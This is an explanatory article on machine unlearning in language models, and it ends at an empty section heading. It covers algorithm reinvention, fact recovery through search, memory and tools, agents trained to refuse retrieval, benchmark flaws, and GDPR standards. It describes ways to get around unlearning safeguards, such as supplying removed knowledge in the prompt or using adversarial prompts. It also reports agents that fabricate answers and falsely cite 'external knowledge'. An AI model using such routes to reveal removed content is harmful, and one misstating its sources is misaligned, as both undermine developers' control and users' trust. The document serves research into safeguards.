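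The unlearning had two stages. First, they fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 example replies that showed no knowledge of the algorithm. To get these in the model's own style, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's reply, and put the real name back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The forget set contained questions about the algorithm, such as what Dijkstra's algorithm is, but none of the programming problems.

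In the recovery test, each problem came with a required running time that ruled out the common alternatives. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds to find a solution. When a submission failed, a second copy of the unlearned model explained what was wrong with it. Each algorithm had eight versions of its problem and 128 attempts at each of three hint levels: no hint, the general idea, and a step-by-step description in words.

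A program passed if it gave correct results within a time limit based on a reference solution. The researchers also read every program that passed, which caught some false successes. One task was to find the value that makes up more than half of a list. The Boyer–Moore majority vote algorithm needs only a candidate and a counter to do this, but Gemma's program checked up to 64 sampled entries instead. It passed the tests but could fail on other lists, so the researchers didn't count it.

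The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for three of the algorithms and the average over all 20.

| Algorithm | Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Qwen Thinking | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Kadane | Qwen Instruct | 99.2 | 82.8 | 75.0 |
| Kadane | Gemma | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Qwen Thinking | 100.0 | 55.5 | 85.9 |
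| Dijkstra | Qwen Instruct | 2.3 | 8.6 | 50.0 |
| Dijkstra | Gemma | 52.3 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Strassen | Qwen Thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Strassen | Qwen Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strassen | Gemma | 60.9 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| All 20 | Qwen Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 72.5 |
| All 20 | Qwen Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 46.6 |
| All 20 | Gemma | 80.3 | 35.2 | 73.2 |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint. Hints that gave the general idea raised average recovery only modestly, to 38.8%, 13.3% and 40.5%. Step-by-step hints raised it much more, but they describe the algorithm in plain language, so those scores show that the unlearned models could still write the code, not that they could rediscover the method.

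Kadane's algorithm finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, and it rests on one small idea. If $e_i$ is the largest sum of a run ending at number $x_i$, then

$$e_i = \max(x_i,\ e_{i-1} + x_i)$$

because the best run either starts at $x_i$ or extends the previous one. The answer is the largest $e_i$. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the values are 3, −2, 4 and 6, so the answer is 6. A model could plausibly find this by thinking about the problem for a while.

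Strassen's algorithm multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices by splitting each into quarters. The obvious way to do this takes eight multiplications of half-sized matrices, but Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which lowers the running time from $O(n^3)$ to

$$T(n) = 7\,T(n/2) + O(n^2) = O(n^{\log_2 7}) \approx O(n^{2.81})$$

The seven products combine sums and differences of the quarters in ways that the ordinary method doesn't suggest. The models failed even though the task stated the target running time, which includes the number 7 and so reveals part of the idea. Only Gemma's result is evidence about unlearning, since neither Qwen model could solve the task without hints before unlearning.

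Models were generally less likely to recover harder algorithms. Of the 18 algorithms used in problems rated by a Chinese programming website, models recovered 11 of the 12 with low difficulty ratings and none of the 6 with higher ones. The low-rated algorithm they didn't recover was majority vote, which is very short but depends on a trick that is easy to miss. Its recovery rate fell from 96.1%, 63.3% and 95.3% to zero on the three models.

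Feedback helped the models succeed more often, but it didn't help them recover more algorithms. Qwen Thinking averaged 20.5% without the critic, 30.1% with a copy of itself as critic and 36.6% with a stronger model. It recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in each case. Without feedback, the model's later attempts became shorter, and it sometimes gave up or blamed the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the first approach a model tries, since later rounds mostly refine it. Every model had the Python interpreter, so the experiment doesn't show how much running code contributed on its own.

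### Remembered or worked out?

A model that succeeds may have re-derived the algorithm or may still remember it. The average forgetting rate, the share of answers to concept questions that revealed nothing about the algorithm, was 96.0% for Qwen Thinking, 94.0% for Qwen Instruct and 90.0% for Gemma. These figures may overstate the forgetting because the judge counted unclear cases as forgotten, and because some multiple-choice questions included "I am not sure" as an option, which a model trained to profess ignorance could pick even if it knew the answer.

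Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting point by repeatedly settling the nearest point not yet settled. It had the lowest forgetting rates, from 72.1% to 82.0%, so the models' success with it is weak evidence of reinvention. Oddly, Gemma also succeeded more often after unlearning than before, so the original success rate can't just measure whether a model knows the algorithm. Kadane's algorithm is a better candidate for reinvention, because Qwen Thinking had a forgetting rate of 100% and still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. But even a 100% forgetting rate on direct questions could mean that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

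Retraining each model without the algorithm would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often the model could invent the algorithm without remembering it. Any leftover memory should only make the task easier, so a model with no memory of the algorithm should do no better. A low rate would therefore be more informative than a high one, which could reflect leftover memory.

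That argument assumes that unlearning doesn't interfere with reasoning, but it may. During unlearning, the judge withheld the reward from any answer that correctly described the algorithm's core mechanism, even if the model presented it as something it had just derived. The training therefore discouraged the reasoning that the recovery test required. In one failed attempt, Qwen Thinking considered processing points in order of their current distance, the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but dismissed it as belonging to a different algorithm. It kept returning to a slower method until it ran out of rounds. A model that had never learned Dijkstra's algorithm might have pursued the idea.

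General ability also declined somewhat. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and its score on a coding test fell from 71.8% to 65.8%. The strong results with step-by-step hints suggest that the models could still write the programs, but not that they could come up with them unaided as well as before. The recovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of a model that had never seen the algorithm.

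In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and only stopped the model from generating tokens that begin the names of relevant algorithms. They included two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Model | Average success, original | Average success, names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% |
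| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% |

Gemma-4-12B's success with Strassen's algorithm fell from 60.9% to 0.8%, although everything it knew about the algorithm was still in its weights. The models seem to use names as cues for retrieving methods, and without the cue they sometimes can't find a method they know. Some of the loss probably comes from blocking ordinary words that share the same tokens, since scores on the general coding and mathematics tests also fell, by an average of 3.7 and 6.0 points, but recovery fell much more, by an average of 23.2 points. A failure to recover an algorithm therefore doesn't show that unlearning erased it.

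### Code as another way of asking

A question could also be put in code, much as it could be put in another language. For example, someone might ask for a fact about the fictional novelist Ada Quill as part of a programming exercise. This is worth testing because changing a question's writing system has strong effects, but hardly any published work seems to have tested it. Research that combines unlearning with code is mostly about making models forget code.

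*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) covers removing outdated knowledge of programming interfaces, and *Scrub It Out!* (2025) covers removing sensitive data that code models have memorized. *Reveal and Release* (2025) tries to remove coding ability itself. With RMU, a model's success rate on Python problems fell from 69.3% to 20.6%, while its score on school mathematics stayed at about 74%. None of these results shows whether a fact unlearned through ordinary questions is still available through code.

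In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn quiz questions about Python so that it could play a beginner whom students teach. Its accuracy dropped from around 85% to below 50% with the largest forget sets, then partly recovered after further training on the answers or on a coach's explanations. That training supplied the missing knowledge again, so the model didn't recover it by reasoning or running code.

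### Small models and leading systems

The three models that unlearned algorithms had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems are likely to have. Zhao and colleagues' evidence shows a limited ability to invent foundational algorithms only in models of roughly this size, though they extend the conclusion to current language models in general. They also cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems built on language models, which have found algorithms better than the best known human designs for some tasks. Leading AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

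A system that can find results nobody knew could presumably rebuild many textbook algorithms from a description of the problem. It might not rebuild all of them, because it may rely on related work that unlearning would also have to remove. Anyone trying to remove Strassen's method from a model, for example, would have to consider all the later methods that build on it.

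## What happens when an unlearned model can search, read and remember?

An unlearned model that can search often recovers much of the knowledge it lost, mostly by looking it up. In one experiment, tools raised an unlearned model's score on facts about famous people from 44.6 to 68.6, above the original model's score without tools. A model with stored memory can also recover a fact if a developer deletes the original record but misses a summary made from it.

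### Why removal doesn't control use

A model with a search tool has no need to reinvent Strassen's algorithm, since it can find a description and read it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits what any unlearning method can achieve. They consider a developer who wants to stop a model from doing something, such as helping with weapons, and they leave privacy requests aside. Capable models can reason about a concept they never trained on if the prompt explains it, so a user can put removed knowledge back through the prompt. Write $M$ for the original model, $\hat M$ for the unlearned one, $x$ for a question about the removed knowledge and $c$ for an explanation in the prompt. The claim is then

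$$\hat M(c, x) \approx M(x)$$

This applies even to exact unlearning, because a model that never saw the knowledge in training can still read it.

In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can restore the concept by defining it in a sentence. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but it would damage what the model knows about zebras. A model can deduce Ada Quill's birthplace from her twin's in a similar way, except that in the tiger example the user supplies the missing information.

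The argument assumes that an unlearned model can still use the removed knowledge when it appears in its context, and that something will put it there. Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments, but others have since tested both assumptions.

The first one fails for many current unlearning methods. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B, the six methods lowered scores on this task by 15.5% to 100%. One question was how an author works his native Kuwait into his French writing. Even with the answer in the prompt, the model unlearned with RMU produced a string of repeated syllables, and the one unlearned with DPO replied only "patrie".

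I don't think this counts for much against the argument, because the models had lost the ability to read about these authors as well as the ability to recall them. Peng and colleagues also trained for 20 passes through the data instead of TOFU's usual 5, which may have made the damage worse. It was also avoidable. They added a third term to the unlearning objective, which keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the facts:

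$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{context}}$$

When the answer was supplied, this raised the average score across three methods from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores on direct questions changed by only 2 or 3 points out of 100 on average. A model can therefore lose a fact and still use it when someone provides it. Peng and colleagues consider this desirable for harmless but protected material, since users may want help with their own records or with a book chapter they supply.

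### Models that never learned the material

Unlearned models aren't ideal for testing the argument, because their weights may still hold some of the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, a looser version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. These models serve much the same purpose as the retain-only model that WMDP lacks.

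To compare recall with reading, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which supports the argument's first assumption. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that filtered models can find an answer in a passage but doesn't show that they can use what they read to carry out a difficult task.

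Circuit breaking had the opposite effect. Like RMU, this method changes a trained model's activations for unwanted text. Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. Peng and colleagues set out to repair this side effect, but it is useful when the material is hazardous.

Filtering lasted much longer than circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on related text, over ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the models were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. But developers have to filter the data before training, so they can't use filtering to meet a deletion request that arrives later, and a blocklist this strict also removes a lot of harmless science. Filtering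 is better suited to broad subjects that a developer can identify in advance than to single facts such as a person's birthplace.

### When the agent looks it up

An agent easily satisfies the second assumption, that something will supply the knowledge, because it can run the search itself. To test this, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made Qwen3-4B unlearn facts about 100 of RWKU's famous people. They then placed the model in an agent with web search, a page reader, Wikipedia search and a database of documents about public figures. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

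| Model | On its own | In the agent, tools off | In the agent, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and a second training stage | – | 45.1 | 47.5 |

With tools, the NPO model scored within 6 points of the original model running in the same agent. Three other unlearning methods gave similar results, with increases of 15.3 to 24.6 points.

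Much of this increase is reacquisition. The original model also gained 16.9 points in the agent, although it hadn't unlearned anything. The NPO model gained 24.0 points, but it also had more answers missing. With tools off, the original was 37.8 points short of a perfect score, and the tools closed 33% of that gap. The NPO model was 54.2 points short, and the tools closed 42%. At 33%, they would have added about 18 points instead of 22.8. The remaining 5 points could come from revived memory, or the facts the original model already knew could also be the easiest ones to find online.

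Results for the Harry Potter books are similar. After NPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.0 on its own and 32.9 with tools, which included a searchable collection of passages from the books. The original model scored only 17.7 without tools, so the unlearned model with tools must have given many answers that the original couldn't have given unaided. In one published example, the model hadn't unlearned anything. Asked what Harry put in his mouth before wading into the lake, it answered "a sugar Quill" on its own and "gillyweed", the right answer, after searching the books.

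At least one other example looks like revived memory. The question mentioned King's horror stories and asked where he was born. On its own, the unlearned model answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. When run as an agent, it searched, described the results as not specific, and gave Stephen King's birthplace as Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". Models don't always describe the source of an answer accurately, but if the search returned nothing useful, the birthplace must still have been in the weights, and running as an agent helped the model retrieve it. Without a retain-only model for comparison, it is hard to tell how often this happens.

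### Training the agent not to look

Chen and colleagues assume that a provider removes facts from a model through unlearning and releases it, and that someone else then builds an agent with it. That person chooses the prompts and tools and may be trying to recover the removed facts. The provider can't block any sources, so it has to train the model itself not to retrieve and reveal those facts.

In the second training stage in the table, the model trains in a simulated agent, and a second model scores each complete attempt, including the searches. On a question about the forgotten subject, a refusal scores +1 and an ambiguous reply +0.3. A suspicious search that exposes nothing scores −0.5, an attempt in which information about the target appears scores −1, and a final answer that reveals the fact scores −2. Questions about other subjects are scored separately, with +1 for a helpful answer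 and −1 for a needless refusal.

The model makes four attempts at each question. Training then favors the attempts that scored better than the average of the four, using

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Suppose the four attempts earn +1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation about 1.08, so $A$ is 1.50, 0.12, −0.35 and −1.27. The refusal becomes much more likely and the leak much less likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to the version that had only been through NPO.

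On Qwen3-4B, this lowered the agent's score on the forgotten facts from 68.6 to 47.5, only 2.4 points above its score with tools off. The agent still used a tool on 63.6% of these questions, down from 76.6%, so the training must also have changed what it searched for or what it did with the results. Two simpler kinds of training lowered the score less: teaching fixed refusals brought it to 59.9, and training on pairs of good and bad attempts brought it to 58.1.

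The effect on neighboring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, varied by model. The score on them fell from 60.6 to 55.8 on Qwen3-4B and from 77.2 to 71.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-8B it rose from 80.7 to 85.7, while the score on forgotten facts dropped from 86.0 to 33.8. When the first stage of unlearning used gradient ascent or DPO instead of NPO, Qwen3-4B's score on neighboring facts also rose, by about a point.

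The effect carried over to search tools that the model hadn't trained with, where it scored 46.7. Prompts written to defeat the effect weakened it, raising the score to 59.6 in the worst case. Evidence about questions that the model hadn't trained on is thin. It comes from 19 questions about Stephen King, on which the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. The judge that Chen and colleagues used gave exactly the same score as people on 64% of 72 attempts. The choice of judge also made a large difference, as the agent scored 53.1 and 60.0 on forgotten facts when they trained it with two other judges.

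Some of the apparent forgetting consists of false answers, which the scale for forgotten subjects doesn't penalize, even though a refusal would be better for the user. In one example, after a search failed to identify the author of a story collection by H. P. Lovecraft, the trained agent named Ramsey Campbell and said that "external knowledge" confirmed it.

It is also unclear how well this training works against someone determined to get the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can usually run the search without the model. The training probably does more for developers who aren't trying to recover anything and may not know what the provider removed. Chen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the provider has to keep the content from being disclosed at all, and they don't regard every answer found in a cited source as a failure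 of unlearning.

### Weights, memory and search in one test

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, AUBench, to compare the three channels under controlled conditions. They made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forget ten of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. The memory is a store of notes, and the system adds the most relevant ones to each prompt. The search tool covers a fixed offline collection of 800 pages, so results don't change from day to day. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer. The table averages them over three unlearning methods: NPO, GradDiff, and gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model (KL).

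| Model and questions | Original model | Unlearned | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, forgotten authors | 49.8 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama, retained authors | 50.2 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, forgotten authors | 43.6 | 19.9 | 26.5 | 9.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen, retained authors | 43.4 | 25.3 | 51.0 | 13.0 | 53.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to removed answers. Whether it could have depends on what the memory held, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the search pages contained any record of the forgotten authors. But according to the description of the setup, the search collection covered all 200 authors and 4,000 facts, and the memory was built from the same profiles.

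The scores fit the caption better, at least for the memory. The clearest case is Llama after KL, because unlearning had hardly affected it, lowering its score on the forgotten authors only from 49.8 to 47.9. Adding memory raised its score on retained authors from 50.4 to 71.2 but lowered its score on forgotten ones to 45.9. GPT-4 invented all the authors in the same way, so if the memory had held notes on both groups, both scores should have risen.

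One published example suggests the opposite. Qwen was asked to explain how the early life of Raven Marais, one of the forgotten authors, shaped Marais's style. Only the answer produced with memory mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which is correct and hard to guess. The detail could have come from a stored note or from the weights.

If the caption is right, the increase in Qwen's score on the forgotten authors from 19.9 to 26.5 isn't reacquisition. Notes about other authors may have helped Qwen recall facts it still held, or write answers that share more words with the reference. The second explanation matters because even a model that has never seen TOFU's authors scores well above zero on word overlap. This makes the results for Qwen after KL hard to interpret. On its own, it forgot the most of the three Qwen versions, with a score of 16.8, but with both memory and search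 it had the highest score on forgotten authors, 36.9. A retain-only agent would settle this. Lin and colleagues include one in their design but not in their main results, which also lack the original model with memory or search.

Search seems to have lowered the scores because the agents used it badly. Scores fell on retained authors too, and Qwen returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions. In the Marais example, the answer with search described a different author's childhood. Lin and colleagues suggest that the altered weights may conflict with the search results. That explanation doesn't fit Llama after KL very well, since the model still gave nearly the original answers from its weights alone. It searched on almost every question, yet its score on retained authors fell from 50.4 to 24.8.

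These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agent could use its tools and did better on neighboring facts with them than without. That agent also had several sources about famous people, whereas AUBench's one search tool may not have covered the forgotten authors at all. In addition, AUBench's scoring penalizes extra or missing words, so a short correct answer taken from a page can score poorly against TOFU's full-sentence reference answers. Chen and colleagues measured only how much of the reference answer, which was usually short, appeared in the reply.

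### Notes that outlive the record

Memory needs separate attention because agents write to it as well as read from it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a loop they call backflow. After a fact is deleted from an agent's memory, the agent may still answer from its weights and save the answer as a new note. Or the fact may be gone from the weights but remain in an old note, and later training on the agent's conversations may return it to the weights.

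Deleting a note therefore means finding everything made from it. Wang and colleagues record which notes come from which, and define the dependents of a set of deleted records $D$ as

$$\text{Dep}(D) = \{v : \text{a chain of derivations leads from some } m \in D \text{ to } v\}$$

Suppose Quill mentions her birthplace in a conversation. The agent later summarizes the conversation in a profile of her, then uses the profile and another source to write a note on Chilean novelists. Deleting only the conversation leaves two copies of the fact. The system would block the conversation from retrieval at once and remove the profile, which has no other source. It would keep the note because it also has another source. The note may still give Quill's birthplace, so keeping it is safe only if the system also rewrites it.

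One test used a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The system first removed 100 exam questions and their answers from the memory, then trained the model's weights to produce random-looking output on those questions. Accuracy on the questions using the memory fell from 78% to 14%, but the whole agent still answered 73% correctly, down from 89%. The agent scored 86% when only the memory was cleaned and 74% when only the weights were changed.

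The original agent answered 91% of new questions from the same exams correctly, so a model that had never seen the forgotten ones would probably get about 90% of them right too. The score of 73% is lower, which suggests that the method suppressed general medical knowledge needed for these questions, not that it forgot poorly. Deleting a record of a medical fact doesn't remove an agent's general knowledge of medicine, so a test with invented patients would show more clearly whether private details had gone.

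Such a test exists for memory alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers planted made-up strings in 50 chat histories and then deleted them. When they deleted only the original messages, the strings could still be extracted at a rate of 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini, because summaries still contained them. Rewriting the summaries cut those rates to 0.11 and 0.10. Deleting both the messages and the summaries brought them to zero. The audit didn't test whether the strings could return later, for example from a backup.

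### What agent jailbreaks show

Research on AI agents has also found that safeguards measured in chat can weaken once a model has tools. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which models often behaved unsafely after gaining access to retrieval.

The failure of refusals in agents is weak evidence about unlearning, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. The finding is more relevant to unlearning methods that teach a model to answer "I don't know". Researchers can test directly whether an agent setting weakens unlearning by putting an unlearned model in an agent with its tools turned off. When Chen and colleagues did this after NPO, the model's score rose by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the original model. This suggests that the agent format alone did little to undo the unlearning, although the test covered only one method on one small model.

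### Which remedy fits which source?

The right remedy depends largely on who controls the source. If the fact is in the agent operator's own systems, the operator can delete it. Xu and colleagues list places to check, including documents, the passages and index entries made from them, saved answers, and snapshots that could restore any of these. In their example, someone's old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a saved response, so deleting only the record leaves the address in the other two. Deletion is the obvious choice for private data, but the operator can't delete a copy that another company holds.

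When the source is public, the operator can restrict what the agent may open. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this restriction with filtered training data. The model would lack the hazardous knowledge, and the provider would connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users. Scientists could still use the material, which they couldn't if the model had lost the ability to read about it. The restriction works only while the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can connect them to other sources.

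Shumailov and colleagues favor filtering a model's inputs and outputs. An output filter can catch a fact whether the model remembered it, deduced it, found it online or computed it by running code. But they expect filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A malicious user can also infer from a refusal to describe one particular recipe that the recipe is worth looking for.

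Among these remedies, only retraining the agent and filtering its training data stay with a model after release, which makes retraining attractive to providers who publish their weights. But each removal takes extra training and can damage the model's knowledge of related facts. A blunter option is to remove a model's skill with a tool. Xu and colleagues report that their method, ToolDelete, lowered performance with the targeted tools from 75.7 to 28.7 and left performance with other tools almost unchanged. Removing the skill of searching, though, would stop the agent from looking up anything, and it wouldn't affect files or messages that earlier searches had produced.

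## What should count as forgotten, and how can a test tell?

What should count as forgotten depends on why someone wants the knowledge removed. If a model can still deduce the fictional Ada Quill's birthplace from her twin's birthplace, the developer may call the unlearning a success when Quill wouldn't. A test can't settle that disagreement, but it can measure how close a model comes to a chosen standard. Many common tests do this badly, and their errors can make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

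### Three possible targets

Under the strict definition of unlearning, the target is equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model behaves like a model trained only on the retained data. A second possible target is inaccessibility, where nobody can extract the fact by any of a stated range of routes. A third is harm prevention, where it doesn't matter what the model knows as long as nobody can use the model to do a particular kind of damage.

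Copyright fits equivalence fairly well. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove the text of Quill's novel *The Copper Almanac*. The model may still be able to name the book's author from reviews, as a retain-only model would. This needn't be a problem, because US copyright protects original expression but not the facts or ideas in it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out. But a model can produce something too close to a protected work without training on unlicensed copies of it. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on Creative Commons images, but these included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and it can still draw something that resembles the character.

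Privacy is a reason to prefer inaccessibility as the standard for forgetting. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data. Someone then gives the model that person's address and other public details and asks about the person's health. The model infers an answer from what it learned about similar people. It meets the standard of equivalence because it was retrained without the person's data, but its answer may still reveal something private.

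For dangerous knowledge, the natural goal is to prevent harm. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, so making every such formula inaccessible could mean removing the whole subject. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows, since a harmless detail may be the one they were missing. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A developer can often trace a fact to particular texts, but a capability can arise from a combination of many harmless pieces of knowledge, with no obvious forget set. They want tests of whether a model can rebuild a capability from what remains. They also warn that removal can backfire, because a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to avoid it.

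### What data protection law asks for

The GDPR's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016) covers personal data "concerning" the person who asks, but how it applies to trained models is still debated, according to Bogen and colleagues. One difficulty is that the law treats data as either deleted or not, whereas unlearning comes in degrees and tests can give only probabilistic assurance.

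The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, has proposed a standard that allows for degrees. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. Both the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that anyone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not, must be "insignificant". Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the opinion as requiring the likelihood to be "insignificant for any data subject", so protecting people well on average wouldn't be enough.

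This standard applies to whole models, not single erasure requests, but it suggests how a regulator might think about indirect routes. Asking a question in Turkish is surely a means that someone is reasonably likely to use, but changing a model's activations is less likely, at least while the developer keeps the weights private.

An outcome-based standard can also be more lenient than equivalence. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should act on requests to remove results from searches for a person's name in EU countries. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information. By analogy, reliable suppression might satisfy some privacy requests even if the fact stays in the weights. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask how hard the information is to extract and whether the developer made a reasonable effort. They think suppression probably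 wouldn't satisfy a law that explicitly required removing the training data.

### Do deducible and public facts have to go?

There is a good case for leaving facts that the model can deduce from what it retains. A model trained only on the retained data could deduce the same facts, so the deduction isn't a fault in the unlearning. Bogen and colleagues add that if a person objects that they never consented to the use of their data, inferences from other people's properly obtained data may not be an issue. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* also lists exceptions to that right, including freedom of expression and information, public health, historical research and legal claims, and some jurisdictions exempt publicly available information. Removing the premises of a deduction would also remove facts that nobody asked to remove, and an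 agent could look up a public fact anyway.

The reply is that people who ask for erasure mostly care about what others can find out. California's privacy regulators treat inferences about someone as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the EDPB's assessment draws on earlier guidance about whether someone can single out or link individuals. A fact on an obscure web page is also less exposed than one a chatbot gives to anyone who asks. The Google ruling depended on a similar difference, since the pages themselves could stay online.

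What should count as forgotten also depends on which facts a request covers. Quill's forget set contained only her birthplace, but the statement that Tomas is her twin is also about her. She could presumably ask for its removal too, which would block the deduction without removing her brother's birthplace. For inferences that remain possible, Bogen and colleagues suggest deleting any that a system has stored and using output suppression for those it could still make.

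Developers can at least report enough for people to apply either standard. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about people's birthplaces correctly before unlearning and 40% afterwards, while the retain-only model answers 35%. For someone assessing the algorithm, residual access is 5 points out of the 60-point gap between the original and retain-only models, or about 8%, which is close to equivalence with the retain-only model. Someone assessing what the public can learn from the model needs the 40%, because that is the share of birthplaces it still gets right.

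### Which facts does a test cover?

A test can miss most of the forget set, or include facts the model is supposed to keep. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found both problems in MUSE, the benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their tool, LUCID, uses a language model to turn the forget and retain texts into two graphs of triples. It deletes every forget-set triple that also appears in the retain set, then uses a second model to write roughly four questions on each remaining fact.

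Around a third of the forget-set facts were also in the retain set. MUSE's own questions covered only 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. Of the 2,922 book facts they covered, 84% were also in the retain set, so a model that answered correctly may have been recalling facts it was meant to keep. These figures are rough, because LUCID counts a fact as covered whenever a question involves the same two names.

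Including the shared facts makes unlearning look less effective than it is. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, 10.5% of answers about the news articles matched the reference wording when the shared facts were included, and 5.3% when they weren't. Jiang and colleagues say at one point that the overlap leads to overestimates of unlearning, but in their results it leads to underestimates.

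They also stress that LUCID found thousands of surviving answers where MUSE had found dozens. This is largely because LUCID asked 69,609 questions about the news articles and MUSE asked 100, so the rates are more useful than the counts. In the table, an answer matches in wording if it contains the whole reference answer, and in meaning if a separate model judges the two to be equivalent.

| News articles | MUSE, wording | MUSE, meaning | LUCID, wording | LUCID, meaning |
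|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33% | 19% | 6.7% | 33.9% |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 18% | 3% | 5.3% | 31.1% |
| NPO with drift penalty | 19% | 6% | 5.4% | 31.0% |
| Task vectors | 33% | 10% | 7.0% | 34.2% |

When answers were judged by meaning, gradient ascent removed 84% of the correct answers to MUSE's questions but only 8% of those to LUCID's. Checking only for the reference wording would have missed most of the correct answers found with LUCID. Oddly, matching by meaning was the stricter criterion on MUSE but the looser one on LUCID, so the two clearly don't measure the same thing.

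The LUCID results don't show how much knowledge survived, because Jiang and colleagues don't report a score for MUSE's retain-only model. The questions are also flawed. In a manual check of the news data, 24% of the extracted facts were inaccurate and 9% of the answers didn't reflect the source. Because LUCID removes only identical triples, it would still penalize a model for deducing Quill's birthplace from facts in the retain set.

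Some questions can also be answered without the fact they are meant to test. Dahal and Xiong, in *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, propose testing whether a model has forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize by asking which physicist who developed relativity won one. A model can answer that from the clue about relativity alone.

### When damage looks like forgetting

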